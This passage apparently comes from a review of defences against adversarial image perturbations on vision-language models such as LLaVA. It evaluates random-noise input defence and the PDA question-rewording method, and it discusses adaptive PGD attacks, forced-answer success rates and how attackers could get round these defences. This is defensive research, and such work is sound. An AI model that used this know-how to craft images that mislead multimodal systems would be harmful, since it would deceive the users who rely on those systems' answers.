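Malik and colleagues tested a simple defence that adds random noise to the image before LLaVA sees it. The noise moved an altered image's features back towards those of the original, raising their cosine similarity from 0.53 to 0.71. Accuracy rose from near zero to a level comparable with that of the robust models, even when the attacker averaged over noise samples. But the protection did not hold against attackers with full knowledge of the defence, so Malik and colleagues recommend it only where the attacker lacks that knowledge.

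### Rephrasing and splitting the question

PDA, which stands for Paraphrase–Decomposition–Aggregation, leaves the image and the model unchanged and varies the question instead. Its full version works as follows.

1. A language model, GPT-4.1-mini by default, rewrites the question in five ways without seeing the image.
2. It splits each version into three simpler questions about visible facts.
3. The vision-language model answers all 15 questions about the image.
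4. The language model combines each group of three answers into one, and a majority vote among the resulting five gives the final answer.

For the traffic light, the simpler questions might ask whether the top lamp is lit or whether the bottom one is green. An image made to produce the answer "red" to one question may not produce consistent answers to all of these.

On VQAv2 with a perturbation budget of 2/255, PDA raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy under attack from 44.5% to 75.4%, while accuracy on unaltered images stayed at about 87%. FARE reached 70.3% in the same test. Xu, Luo and Liu then used expectation over transformations to attack PDA's random rewordings, its random splits, or both.

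| Attack | No defence | PDA |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD, 2/255 | 45% | 75% |
| Ordinary PGD, 8/255 | 39% | 72% |
| Adapted to the rewordings | 41% | 72% |
| Adapted to the splits | 40% | 70% |
| Adapted to both | 42% | 74% |

PDA thus lost at most five points to the adapted attacks, but there are good reasons to doubt that those attacks were strong. The undefended model kept 39% at 8/255, although Malik and colleagues reduced undefended LLaVA to zero at that bound. Given enough samples, the attack adapted to both random steps should do at least as well as those adapted to one, but it barely improved on ordinary PGD. Gradients also can't pass through GPT-4.1-mini, so an attacker needs a substitute for the steps it performs, and a poor one would make the defence look stronger than it is.

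Much simpler processing also undid most of the damage from the fixed attack. JPEG compression alone raised accuracy from 45% to 68%, and random changes to the image raised it to 70%. An attacker who expected either step could include it in the optimisation.

PDA also slows the model down. On an image classification test with LLaVA-1.5-13B, the full version took 15.5 seconds per image, compared with 4.5 seconds without PDA. A lighter version took 5.5 seconds but gave less protection on VQA.

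PDA's white-box results all measure lost accuracy, so they don't show how well it prevents a forced answer. It should work well against an attack tied to one wording. If five rewordings succeeded independently at the 3.5% rate of Wang and colleagues' ordinary attack on InternVL-2.5, the target answer would win the majority vote about 0.04% of the time. At the 97.1% rate of Attention Hijacking, it would win more than 99.9% of the time. Splitting the question could still help, since the attacker would also have to control the answers to the simpler questions. An attack that copies another photograph's features might do this, because it can make all the answers fit the same false scene.
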